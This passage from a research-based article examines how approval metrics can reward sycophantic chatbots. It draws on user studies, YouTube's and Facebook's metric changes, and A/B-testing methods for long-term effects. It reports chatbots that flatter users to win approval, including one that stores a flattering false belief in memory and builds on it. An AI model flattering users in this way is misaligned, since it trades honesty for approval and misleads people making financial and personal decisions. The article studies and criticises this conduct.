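|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | n/a | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.24 |

People liked the most accurate version least, but extra sycophancy didn't make the chatbot more popular than the baseline, which already agreed with users much of the time. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and neither this rate nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly between versions. The 95% interval for the objective version's advantage over the baseline in email quality ran from −0.13 to +0.18 points. Feedback improved the emails by only 0.30 points on average, so the study can't rule out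 an advantage of more than half that size.

The three columns also come from different tasks. The accuracy figures are from benchmark questions on which a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer, which nobody did in the email task. The "gap" in the title therefore compares results across settings, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. They also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, because the objective version was told both to correct mistakes and to skip unnecessary praise. The lesson for a company is to measure success on requests where agreement could do damage. A company that tested the objective version only on emails would have seen a large fall in approval and no benefit to offset it.

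In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured approval and performance on the same tasks, and their results go against the approval-seeking hypothesis. Each of 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing savings between investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with a baseline assistant, or a chat with an assistant told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

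On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat (p < 0.05), even though 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, though that difference was not significant in every analysis. But it made people surer of their choices than the baseline did, so it would have scored higher on a survey that asked "Are you confident in your decision?"

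Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference is not significant at the 5% level. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if flattery won approval. The setting may partly explain this, since many tasks paid a bonus for a good answer and each person tried both versions within an hour. In contrast, a user in an A/B test sees only one model, often discusses her own life, and may never learn the right answer.

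Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that current assistants may already be about as agreeable as people want. If so, approval metrics will fall when a company makes its model franker, but may barely change when an update makes it more sycophantic.

Li and colleagues ran a longer study, in which participants switched weekly among non-empathetic, standard and empathetic versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach for six weeks. Empathy isn't necessarily approval-seeking, but the study shows how ratings and behavior can diverge. The non-empathetic version had the highest average usefulness rating (4.06 out of 5, against 3.87 for the empathetic one), but self-reported daily steps rose by an average of 99 over a week with the empathetic version and fell by 96 with the non-empathetic one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The analysis covers 13 of the 33 people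 who enrolled, and the uncertainty on each weekly change was roughly 800 to 1,300 steps.

Two results did reach significance. Intention to follow the advice and confidence in being able to do so improved faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by about 0.01 points a day. The p-values were .031 and .047 among many outcomes tested, so both results need replication. Of the 18 people who didn't finish, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version, three to the empathetic one, and six to neither. Chance would produce a three-way split that uneven about one time in five.

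The clearest change was a rise in reported steps of about 69 for each day a participant had been in the study. This had little to do with empathy, since it happened whichever version was in use. Some participants said that knowing the bot would ask about their exercise kept them exercising. If a company had moved everyone to a new version in the fourth week and compared steps before and after, it would have credited the new model with an improvement that was already under way.

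## How YouTube and Facebook changed the metrics they optimized

Engineers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, had to decide which user reactions to trust years before ChatGPT existed. YouTube and Facebook each shifted from a proxy metric that had served users badly to one they expected to follow users' interests more closely, then found faults in the new one too. Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's changes comes from the company. For Facebook, outsiders also have internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

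### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and put them on a single "Trending" page, as Cristos Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011. His team used machine learning to choose videos that would maximize clicks. Views surged, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, which is based on an interview with him.

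Viewers click before seeing the video, so a click measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail image. Someone who wanted footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. If she tried four such videos before finding the footage, the system counted five views, when showing her the footage first would have produced only one. Bad recommendations could therefore raise the metric, as long as users kept trying.

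In March 2012 YouTube told video makers that time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. The announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. YouTube made the switch on March 15, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. A team that used views as the success metric in an A/B test would have rejected the change. But Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people were visiting the site and that watch time was clearly rising.

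YouTube made this change for everyone, so the public figures come from a version change rather than a randomized test. The fall in views is still convincing evidence of the change's effect, because little else could remove a fifth of YouTube's views on the day of the switch. The longer-run figures are weaker evidence. Business Insider cites a report that average watch time reached four minutes in May 2012, up from one minute the year before, but most of that year had passed before the switch. When YouTube extended the change to search in October, it summed up its experiments as "less clicking, more watching", but gave no numbers and did not describe the design.

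A rise in watch time is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the system now chose videos to raise it. YouTube's August 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* made that inference, saying that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier". The post added that longer viewing gave YouTube's partners more chances to earn money, and it gave YouTube more chances to show ads. A company has less reason to look for faults in a proxy metric that also brings in revenue.

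Watch time corrected the fault that had prompted the change. People leave a misleading video within seconds, so their clicks add little to its watch time. According to Businessworld, most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear. One creator phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow thought the videos had been misleading. Other creators tried to game the new metric. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would work reliably, since it was optimizing each video's contribution to a longer viewing session.

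### Why YouTube added surveys

Watch time is also flawed, because it counts minutes people regret the same as minutes they are glad to have spent. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

YouTube's answer was a metric that it calls valued watchtime. It works in three steps:

1. The company asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and to say why they gave a very low or a high rating.
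2. It counts the watch time as valued only if the rating is four or five stars.
3. Since most people never fill in a survey, engineers train a model to predict the rating that each viewer would have given. They keep some real responses out of the training data and use them to check the predictions.

The check shows how well the model predicts survey answers among people who answer surveys, but not whether people who ignore surveys would have answered similarly or whether five-star videos benefited viewers. Goodrow doesn't say in his post when YouTube began using the surveys this way. Fortune (2019) reported in April on new internal metrics for the quality of watch time. YouTube declined to comment on them, and a spokeswoman said only that the company measured success in many ways.

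Surveys were not enough either, because, as Goodrow points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. This resembles sycophancy more closely than clickbait does, because the user is both pleased and misinformed. For news and information, YouTube therefore added human evaluators who don't share the viewer's stake in the answer. They use public guidelines to grade the accuracy and reputation of a sample of videos and channels, with doctors and other experts for health topics. A model trained to imitate their grades then grades the rest of the site. YouTube demotes anything classed as "borderline", and these judgments can override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

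According to Goodrow, when YouTube demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. He doesn't say whether he is comparing random groups or two periods, but random groups seem more likely. YouTube told Business Insider that its watch time was growing by 50% a year, which works out to about 9% in two and a half months, so a before-and-after comparison would probably have shown a much larger rise. In 2019, YouTube began demoting borderline videos. This reduced by 70% the time people in the United States spent on borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure doesn't measure whether viewers were happier or better informed.

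Critics have accused YouTube of promoting extreme videos because they hold people's attention. Goodrow answers that most viewers don't want such videos, that many advertisers avoid them, and that recent outside studies found that recommendations don't steer people toward extremes. He adds that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. That average is weak evidence, because a video can be unpopular overall and still hold a small group of people for hours, and because YouTube was already demoting such videos when Goodrow wrote.

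### Facebook puts a price on each reaction

Facebook changed its metrics after a decline in activity. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes internal memos saying that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017 and that people had for years been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends, but a data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined".

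In January 2018 Facebook announced a new ranking for its News Feed, the personalized list of posts users scroll through. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also predict which posts would start conversations between friends, and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than interacting with people, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook had slightly overvalued time and undervalued interactions. Staff also had a commercial motive, because they feared users would eventually leave.

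Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 article for CNN, describes from internal notes how staff built it in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

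| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report almost the same scale, but with 30 points for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

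A comment could qualify as significant with as few as five different words, so an insult such as "You are a complete idiot" could count. A holiday photo with 100 likes from friends scores 100 points, if those likes count in full. A news story scores more, 108 points (12 × 30 × 0.3), if twelve strangers each leave one angry sentence that qualifies as significant.

The surveys were unlikely to reveal this problem. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the questions appeared to cover types of interaction but not what the posts or comments contained. Facebook also gave reshares more weight than one might expect from the answers. Many users said they cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

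### The results of the new metric

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had run three tests of MSI on a subset of users before the launch, with different strengths of the scale. Hagey and Horwitz describe further tests from August 2018. Time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. A November 2019 research note, which Metz quotes, called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018. The note lists time spent on News Feeds among the improvements. This is hard to reconcile with the *Journal*'s account, unless people spent more time on the feed and less on the rest of Facebook.

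MSI's effects varied by country, which the averages didn't show. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had put 11 countries on a mixture with more video. By early 2019, about a year after the change to MSI, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for it no longer served the company's own goal of increasing sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

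Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users thought their feeds had become worse. Interactions had improved while opinions of the product fell, which is roughly what one would expect from an approval-seeking chatbot. But the reported findings don't include a comparison with users who had kept the old ranking, and 2018 was a bad year for Facebook's reputation generally, so the ranking change may not have caused the fall in opinions.

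The most serious charge was that MSI favored anger. The evidence for this is plentiful but mostly not experimental:

- Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that divisive content was doing best. His example was a post about things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He had access to good data, but he had also lost traffic because of the change.
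- A Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and then saw the problem across 13 other popular publishers and domains. That is a correlation, and upsetting news would attract both clicks and negative comments under any ranking.
- Political parties in Europe told Facebook researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. This is direct testimony about a motive, though parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices.
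- An outside report from 2019, summarized by Nieman Lab (2021), found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about political and social debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017. Facebook introduced MSI during that period, and the figure doesn't separate its effect from that of the clashes. Later comparisons are also hard to interpret. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists several further changes after 2018, including one that made civic content appear less often, and notes that Facebook often made such changes gradually and around major events.

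### The angry reaction

In 2017, before it introduced MSI, Facebook had already given reaction emojis five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* article, that an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like, so the post has presumably made a stronger impression. Good and bad impressions counted equally. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although clicking it would make Facebook show them more of the same.

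In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. Critics have objected to the *Post*'s emphasis on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that Facebook had weighted all the new emojis rather than singling out anger, and that the consequences were unintended. Reason (2021) adds that people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million.

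The critics are right that angry reactions added little to the total. With 63 billion likes a week at one point each and emoji reactions at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three kinds of click. But Facebook ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on some of the worst posts. A false story with 1,000 angry reactions got as many points from them as another post got from 5,000 likes.

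Staff proposed several times to give the anger emoji less weight. In 2019 a plan to give the emojis different values failed at the last minute because, a staff member later wrote, "the voice of caution won out". In 2020, after further research found that people dislike getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook reduced all the emojis to 1.5 points. That September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two points. Staff had also considered half a point for anger, and asked the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public.

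The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. If the result holds, the earlier weighting had exposed users to more of this content without making them more active. But the *Post* doesn't report how the data scientists made the comparison. In the same revision, the company also stopped counting one-character comments (a lone full stop had been worth 15 likes), so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement.

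Facebook also demoted suspect posts by cutting their ranking scores, for example in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion, and halving those scores still left the posts at the top of the feed. Staff had added the demotions without checking that they were large enough to offset very high scores.

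### What Facebook removed for civic and health posts

One component of the ranking, which staff called "downstream MSI", drew particular criticism. It predicted how many comments and shares a post would get from people further down the chain of reshares, and raised the post's position accordingly. A user could therefore see a post partly because strangers several reshares away were expected to argue about it.

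Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun as a stand-in for users' well-being, and Facebook was now using it to decide which of the metric's side effects to fix.

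The fix covered only two topics, so it missed any civic post that a program failed to recognize as civic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, says this happened often in countries at risk of violence. Staff proposed a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three arms, together covering 3% of users, would each get one change, and a control arm would cover 1%. One change removed the downstream component for every topic, and the other two slowed or demoted posts that had already passed through several reshares. The test was designed to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and sessions, which would show each change's drawbacks as well as its benefits, but the plan contains no results.

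Another test stopped using engagement to rank posts about vaccines. MPR News' *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users* (2021) reports that researchers changed the feeds of more than 6,000 users in four countries so that the system chose these posts for their trustworthiness. The users saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more from health authorities. The figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or got vaccinated.

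Facebook began asking users in 2019 which posts were worth their time (*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019). It later reduced the role of engagement in ranking political posts more widely. In August 2021, it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to negative feedback (*Political Content in Feeds*, 2021). Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the *Journal* that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

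### The "bad for the world" experiment

The clearest known conflict between users' judgment and engagement came from experiments that Facebook staff called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments, based on an internal summary that the *New York Times* obtained.

Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict these judgments and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad. In early tests this made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set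 of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first version but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

Sessions served as a guardrail metric here, and a change that reflected users' own considered answers was held back because it made them open the app less. A guardrail on usage protects users only when using the product is good for them. Chatbot companies that rely on retention also face the question of whether using their product is good for users.

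This doesn't clearly show that Facebook chose usage over its users' welfare, however. The *Times* doesn't say how large the fall in sessions was. In the survey, users judged what was bad for the world, and someone may consider a post harmful to society and still want to know about it. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the paper had no power over these decisions. His statement is compatible with the summary, which gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying another approach but doesn't explain the final approval.

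Reducing harmful content doesn't always reduce use. Sessions fell in this experiment, but activity held steady when Facebook stopped rewarding anger, and watch time rose slightly when YouTube demoted tabloid videos. A company has to measure the effect on use for each change.

### Facebook's defense and the election experiments

Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s reporting within days. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that it was "just plain false" that Facebook ignores inconvenient research, and that the *Journal* had quoted selectively. He argued that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that rejecting a proposal doesn't mean nobody considered it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.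 A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had counted likes, comments and shares before.

Clegg has a point about rejected proposals, and the documents record several that Facebook adopted. But few of the researchers had claimed that Facebook caused the world's divisions. They made the narrower claim that MSI gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material, and Stone's answer doesn't address it.

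Experiments during the 2020 US election later tested some effects of ranking on consenting participants. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that three months of altered feeds significantly changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their attitudes or behavior off the platforms. An analysis in Tech Policy Press says that removing reshared posts in one experiment substantially reduced political content from untrustworthy sources, and connects this with what the *Journal* and the Associated Press had reported from inside Facebook. Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, took the studies as further evidence that features like these don't by themselves cause harmful polarization.

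These studies are much better evidence than anything in the leaked memos on whether a few months of a different feed changes a person's politics, but they can't test the Polish party's complaint. The researchers changed the feeds of some users, while publishers and politicians kept writing for the ordinary ranking that everyone else had. If MSI made posts angrier, it did so in both arms, so comparing the arms doesn't measure that effect.

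### A recommender selects and a chatbot writes

That blind spot mostly disappears with a chatbot, because no publisher stands between the company and the user. YouTube and Facebook choose from what other people have made. "The content is already there", Goodrow told Business Insider, and the company's job was to help viewers find it. YouTube can't recommend a video praising a man's plan to sell frozen soup by subscription unless someone has made one, but a chatbot can write that praise in a few seconds, mention his savings and his late father's recipe, and revise it if he seems unconvinced.

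Training a chatbot on predicted approval changes its writing directly, while Facebook's metric changed what people posted only after publishers and political parties noticed which posts did well. But a chatbot company can also train its own model to be franker, whereas Facebook couldn't tell Polish politicians how to write.

The remedies also differ. Thousands of people may watch the same video, so YouTube can combine their ratings, have an expert check the video once, and demote it for everyone. A chatbot's reply usually has a single reader, and graders can examine only a sample of replies. By the time they find a bad one, it has usually already affected its reader, so the company has to change the model to improve future replies.

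People who click on a misleading thumbnail quickly see that the video isn't what they wanted and leave, so watch time could reveal a trick that had increased clicks. Flattery may take much longer to disappoint people. The man with the soup plan will probably rate his conversations highly until he runs out of money.

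## Why short tests can favor the wrong model

An A/B test measures a new model's effect only while the test runs, usually for days or weeks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) explains that a long test occupies a lot of user traffic and can delay the next version of the product, so companies have good reasons to stop early. But people's reactions to a model can change as they use it, so the model that wins a two-week test may not be the better one over six months.

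### How an effect changes with exposure

To see such a change, analysts plot the difference between the arms against the time since each user first got the new version. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, split this difference into two parts:

D(t) = τ + δ(t)

Here τ is the effect on a user's first day with the new version, and δ(t) is how much the effect has changed after *t* days. If the curve of the effect over time levels off, its final height is the long-term effect. A two-week test covers only the start of that curve, and a chat model's effect can change over time for several reasons.

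Some early approval is a response to novelty. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes novelty as a desire to use new technology that tends to fade, and primacy as use that grows as people adopt the technology. Users may therefore give extra hearts to a chat model with a fresh style for a while, and fewer to a blunter model until they adjust. Microsoft saw a strong novelty effect when it made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new tab. Users were probably surprised and tried the link several times, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 Microsoft paper that shares its main title with the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu. The surprise wore off, but the long-term effect was still positive.

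Repetition can also weaken a reaction, an effect psychologists call habituation. A user may enjoy it the first time an assistant calls her question insightful. By the hundredth time, she skips to the second sentence, even though she hasn't decided anything about the assistant's honesty.

Users learn to distrust an assistant's praise when they see evidence that it was wrong. If an assistant calls a draft superb and an editor then harshly criticizes it, the writer will discount the assistant's next compliment, even if it is deserved. This distrust can erase an approval-seeking model's early advantage. It can also hurt an honest model that replaces it, because users will doubt that model's praise too.

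Delayed harm may be undetectable until it occurs. The freelancer who deducted her whole rent is content until the tax office writes to her, so satisfaction among people like her stays flat for months and then drops. A two-week test could miss this drop even with ten million people.

The assistant can change over time as well as the user, because some assistants save facts about people or draw on their earlier conversations. A new user starts with an empty memory. Three months later, it may spare her from explaining her job again, but it may also contain the claim that she is a gifted physicist, which the model saved after one flattering conversation and now builds on in every other conversation. A short test measures the model before much of this memory has accumulated.

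Lastly, dissatisfied users leave and stop supplying data, so the average rating among active users can rise even though nobody's opinion has improved. Dmitriev and colleagues list this survivorship bias among the pitfalls of long experiments. Unlike the other problems, it can get worse the longer the test runs.

### An invented example

Suppose a company randomly assigns 154,000 people to each arm on the same day and follows them for 12 weeks. The new model is more encouraging about users' plans, and bad plans take about six weeks to start failing. The numbers in this table are invented.

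| Week since assignment | Active users, old model | Active users, new model | Change in hearts per assigned user | Change in hearts per active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | +15% | +15% |
| 2 | 74% | 74% | +12% | +12% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% | +9% | +9% |
| 6 | 63% | 63% | +8% | +8% |
| 8 | 60% | 59% | +7% | +9% |
| 10 | 58% | 56% | +6% | +10% |
| 12 | 57% | 54% | +5% | +11% |

Approval is higher from the first day, but part of the increase fades as the novelty wears off. A 28-day retention test would end after week 4 with more hearts and no loss of users, so the company would release the model. By week 12 the new model has lost three points of retention, or about 4,600 of the people assigned to it.

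Hearts per active user, in the last column, reach their lowest point in week 6 and then rise because some of the least satisfied users have left. An analyst who looked only at active users would wrongly conclude that people were starting to like the model more. Hearts per assigned user keep falling because that average includes everyone who left.

Simionato and colleagues propose a measure that counts departures. For each day they multiply the average outcome among active users, *m*, by the share of users still active, *S*, and add up the products. The difference between the arms is the change in expected remaining lifetime value:

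Σ m_new(t) S_new(t) − Σ m_old(t) S_old(t)

They tested it in simulations based on 14 days of clicks from 41,768 real users. In one set, they gave treated users a temporary early boost in clicks and made them leave faster. A conventional analysis of the first week showed a gain of 0.32 in their click metric. The estimated long-term effect among active users was only 0.02, and remaining lifetime value changed by −0.70. Because they built the losses into the data, the simulations show that the three measures can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

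The choice of outcome still matters. In the invented example, the new model gets more hearts per assigned user in every week shown, so it would also have the higher lifetime total of hearts despite the departures.

### Bing, Google and Facebook

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. The 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better beside the bad results. Microsoft's executives had set share of searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that used those goals to judge a short test would have concluded that the bug had improved Bing.

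The paper finds the mistake by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for Bing because more sessions suggest that people found Bing worth coming back to. A session is a run of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. More queries per session may only mean that people are struggling, and the number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test because the company decides how many people go into each arm.

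The paper infers that the bug would have driven users away from Bing in the long run, but it did not measure this. It does report that after a bug gave users "a really bad experience", the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later.

Google measured the delayed response more directly. A search page with more ads may earn more at first, but users also learn whether the ads deserve attention. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies, usually about three months long, of this learning. In ten of the changes tested to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, at roughly the same rate in all ten. According to the abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the quality of the ads people had previously seen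 or clicked drove the change. People became more willing to click after good ads and learned to ignore ads after bad ones.

Partly because of these findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reported positive effects on both users and the business. Unearned praise may also lose its value over time, but probably more slowly, since flattery takes longer than a bad ad to disappoint people.

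Facebook would have rejected the version that eventually did better if it had run only a short test. When a team there tried sending people only a few notifications, use of Facebook fell at first. "Notifications: why less is more" (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023) quotes the team's account, which says they kept the experiment running for a year because they suspected more satisfied users would eventually use the product more. Use slowly recovered, and after a year people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more. The team thinks that people who were interrupted less came to open the app more of their own accord. That is plausible, although survivorship bias could explain part of such a recovery if the average leaves out people who had stopped using Facebook. A franker chat model might similarly lose approval in its first month and gain users' trust later.

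Such reversals seem to be uncommon in ordinary tests. The 2012 Microsoft paper found no experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most effects were stable, and significant ones more often grew than shrank. This is a good reason not to excuse every bad early result by saying that users need time to adjust. It is weaker evidence against delayed harm, because a test that ends after a few weeks can't detect a reversal that would have come later.

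The paper also explains why early results so often seem to show a trend. Chance error is largest when there is little data, so even if a change has no effect, the day 1 result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range of normal chance variation for day 21. As more data come in, the estimate moves back toward zero. If it started below zero, a hopeful team can mistake this for steady improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the result rose for four days in a row even though both arms were getting the same product.

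### Keeping a holdout

The most direct remedy is a holdout, a random group that the company keeps on the old version for a long time:

1. Before the release, the company randomly selects a small share of users, such as 2%.
2. It gives the new model to everyone else and keeps the selected users on the old one.
3. Every month it compares the two groups, counting everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left.

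Some companies also keep a group of users who get none of their recent changes. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that platforms such as Facebook do this to measure the combined effect of many experiments over time. Collis and his co-researchers used Facebook's holdout group for a study of advertising that covered nine years. A company could use such a group to detect a loss that builds up over ten updates, each with too slight an effect to fail its own test, but not to identify which update was to blame.

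A holdout works only if the company can keep recognizing the same people. Many websites identify visitors by cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. A visitor who deletes her cookies looks like one user who left and another who joined, and she may be assigned to the other arm. If 30% of visitors lose their identifiers and the system reassigns them at random, about 15% of the people in each arm will have spent their earlier weeks in the other one. A 3-point effect of that earlier exposure will then appear to be about 2.1 points.

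Accounts are more reliable than cookies, but a person may have one account at work and another at home, or use the assistant without signing in. She may also send her serious questions to a rival's assistant and keep this one for chatting, and the company will still count her as retained. People in the holdout can switch products too, especially if they read about a new model they can't get.

Holdouts also cost money, because the company has to maintain the old version and give up any benefit of the new one for those users. If the company suspects that either model does harm, keeping people on that model is an ethical problem.

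### Giving both arms the same model again

A holdout measures the total difference between the arms, but it doesn't separate how people react to today's replies from what they have learned over the past months. Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could not separate the two with a statistical model. The immediate effect of a change varied with the season and with other updates to Google's systems, and even a small variation could hide the learning they wanted to measure.

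They solved the problem by adding a post-period:

1. In a pre-period, both arms get the old version, to check that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, one arm gets the new version, often for about three months.
3. In the post-period, both arms get the same version again.

In the post-period, both arms use the same model, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the earlier exposure. If a company returns both arms of a chatbot test to the old model, and the people who had used the flattering model then ask for more second opinions than the other arm, they probably learned to distrust the assistant.

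Microsoft came across the same effect while investigating strange results in some Bing tests. Bing had assigned the same groups of users to one experiment after another, and the groups were still affected by the previous one. In an experiment that the 2012 paper describes, both arms had the same version for 7 days, then different versions for 47 days, and then the same version again. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. Microsoft wanted to remove this carryover by reshuffling users between experiments, but a post-period is used to measure it.

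The obvious drawback of a post-period is delay, because the company has to wait for the treatment period to end. People's habits also begin to change back as soon as both arms get the same version. The switch may upset people too. Someone attached to the warmer model may complain when it disappears because she misses it, rather than because of anything it taught her. Moving both arms to the new model avoids that problem, but the model would still be a novelty for half of the users.

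A chatbot's post-period is harder to interpret if the assistant keeps the notes it made during the test. The two arms then have the same model but different memories, so comparing them measures the combined effect of what the user and the assistant have learned. The company could separate the two effects by deleting the notes, but users would notice that too.

### Comparing different lengths of exposure

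Google's team didn't want to wait for the post-period to measure learning, so they added a group that let them measure it during the test. Each day they randomly selected cookies from a large pool that otherwise got the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. They compared these newcomers with people who had been getting the new version since the start. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so the difference between them came from past exposure.

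Daily switching would suit a chatbot badly, because a person's assistant would change its manner for one day and then change back. A slower version could work like this:

1. At the start, the company randomly divides its users into four groups.
2. It switches one group to the new model immediately, another after four weeks and another after eight, and leaves the last on the old model.
3. On the same day in week 12, it compares groups with 12, 8, 4 and 0 weeks of exposure.

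With the invented numbers above, the shares of users still active would be 54%, 56%, 57% and 57%, if the effect depends only on the length of exposure. The company would see that the losses begin between the fourth and eighth week. A holiday or a news story can't explain this pattern by itself, since all four groups went through the same 12 weeks. But each group is smaller than an arm in a two-way test, so the estimates are less precise.

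The starting dates have to be random, because people who signed up early may be keener than those who signed up later. Simionato and colleagues assigned entry dates at random in their simulations, so those results don't show how well their method works when early and late users differ.

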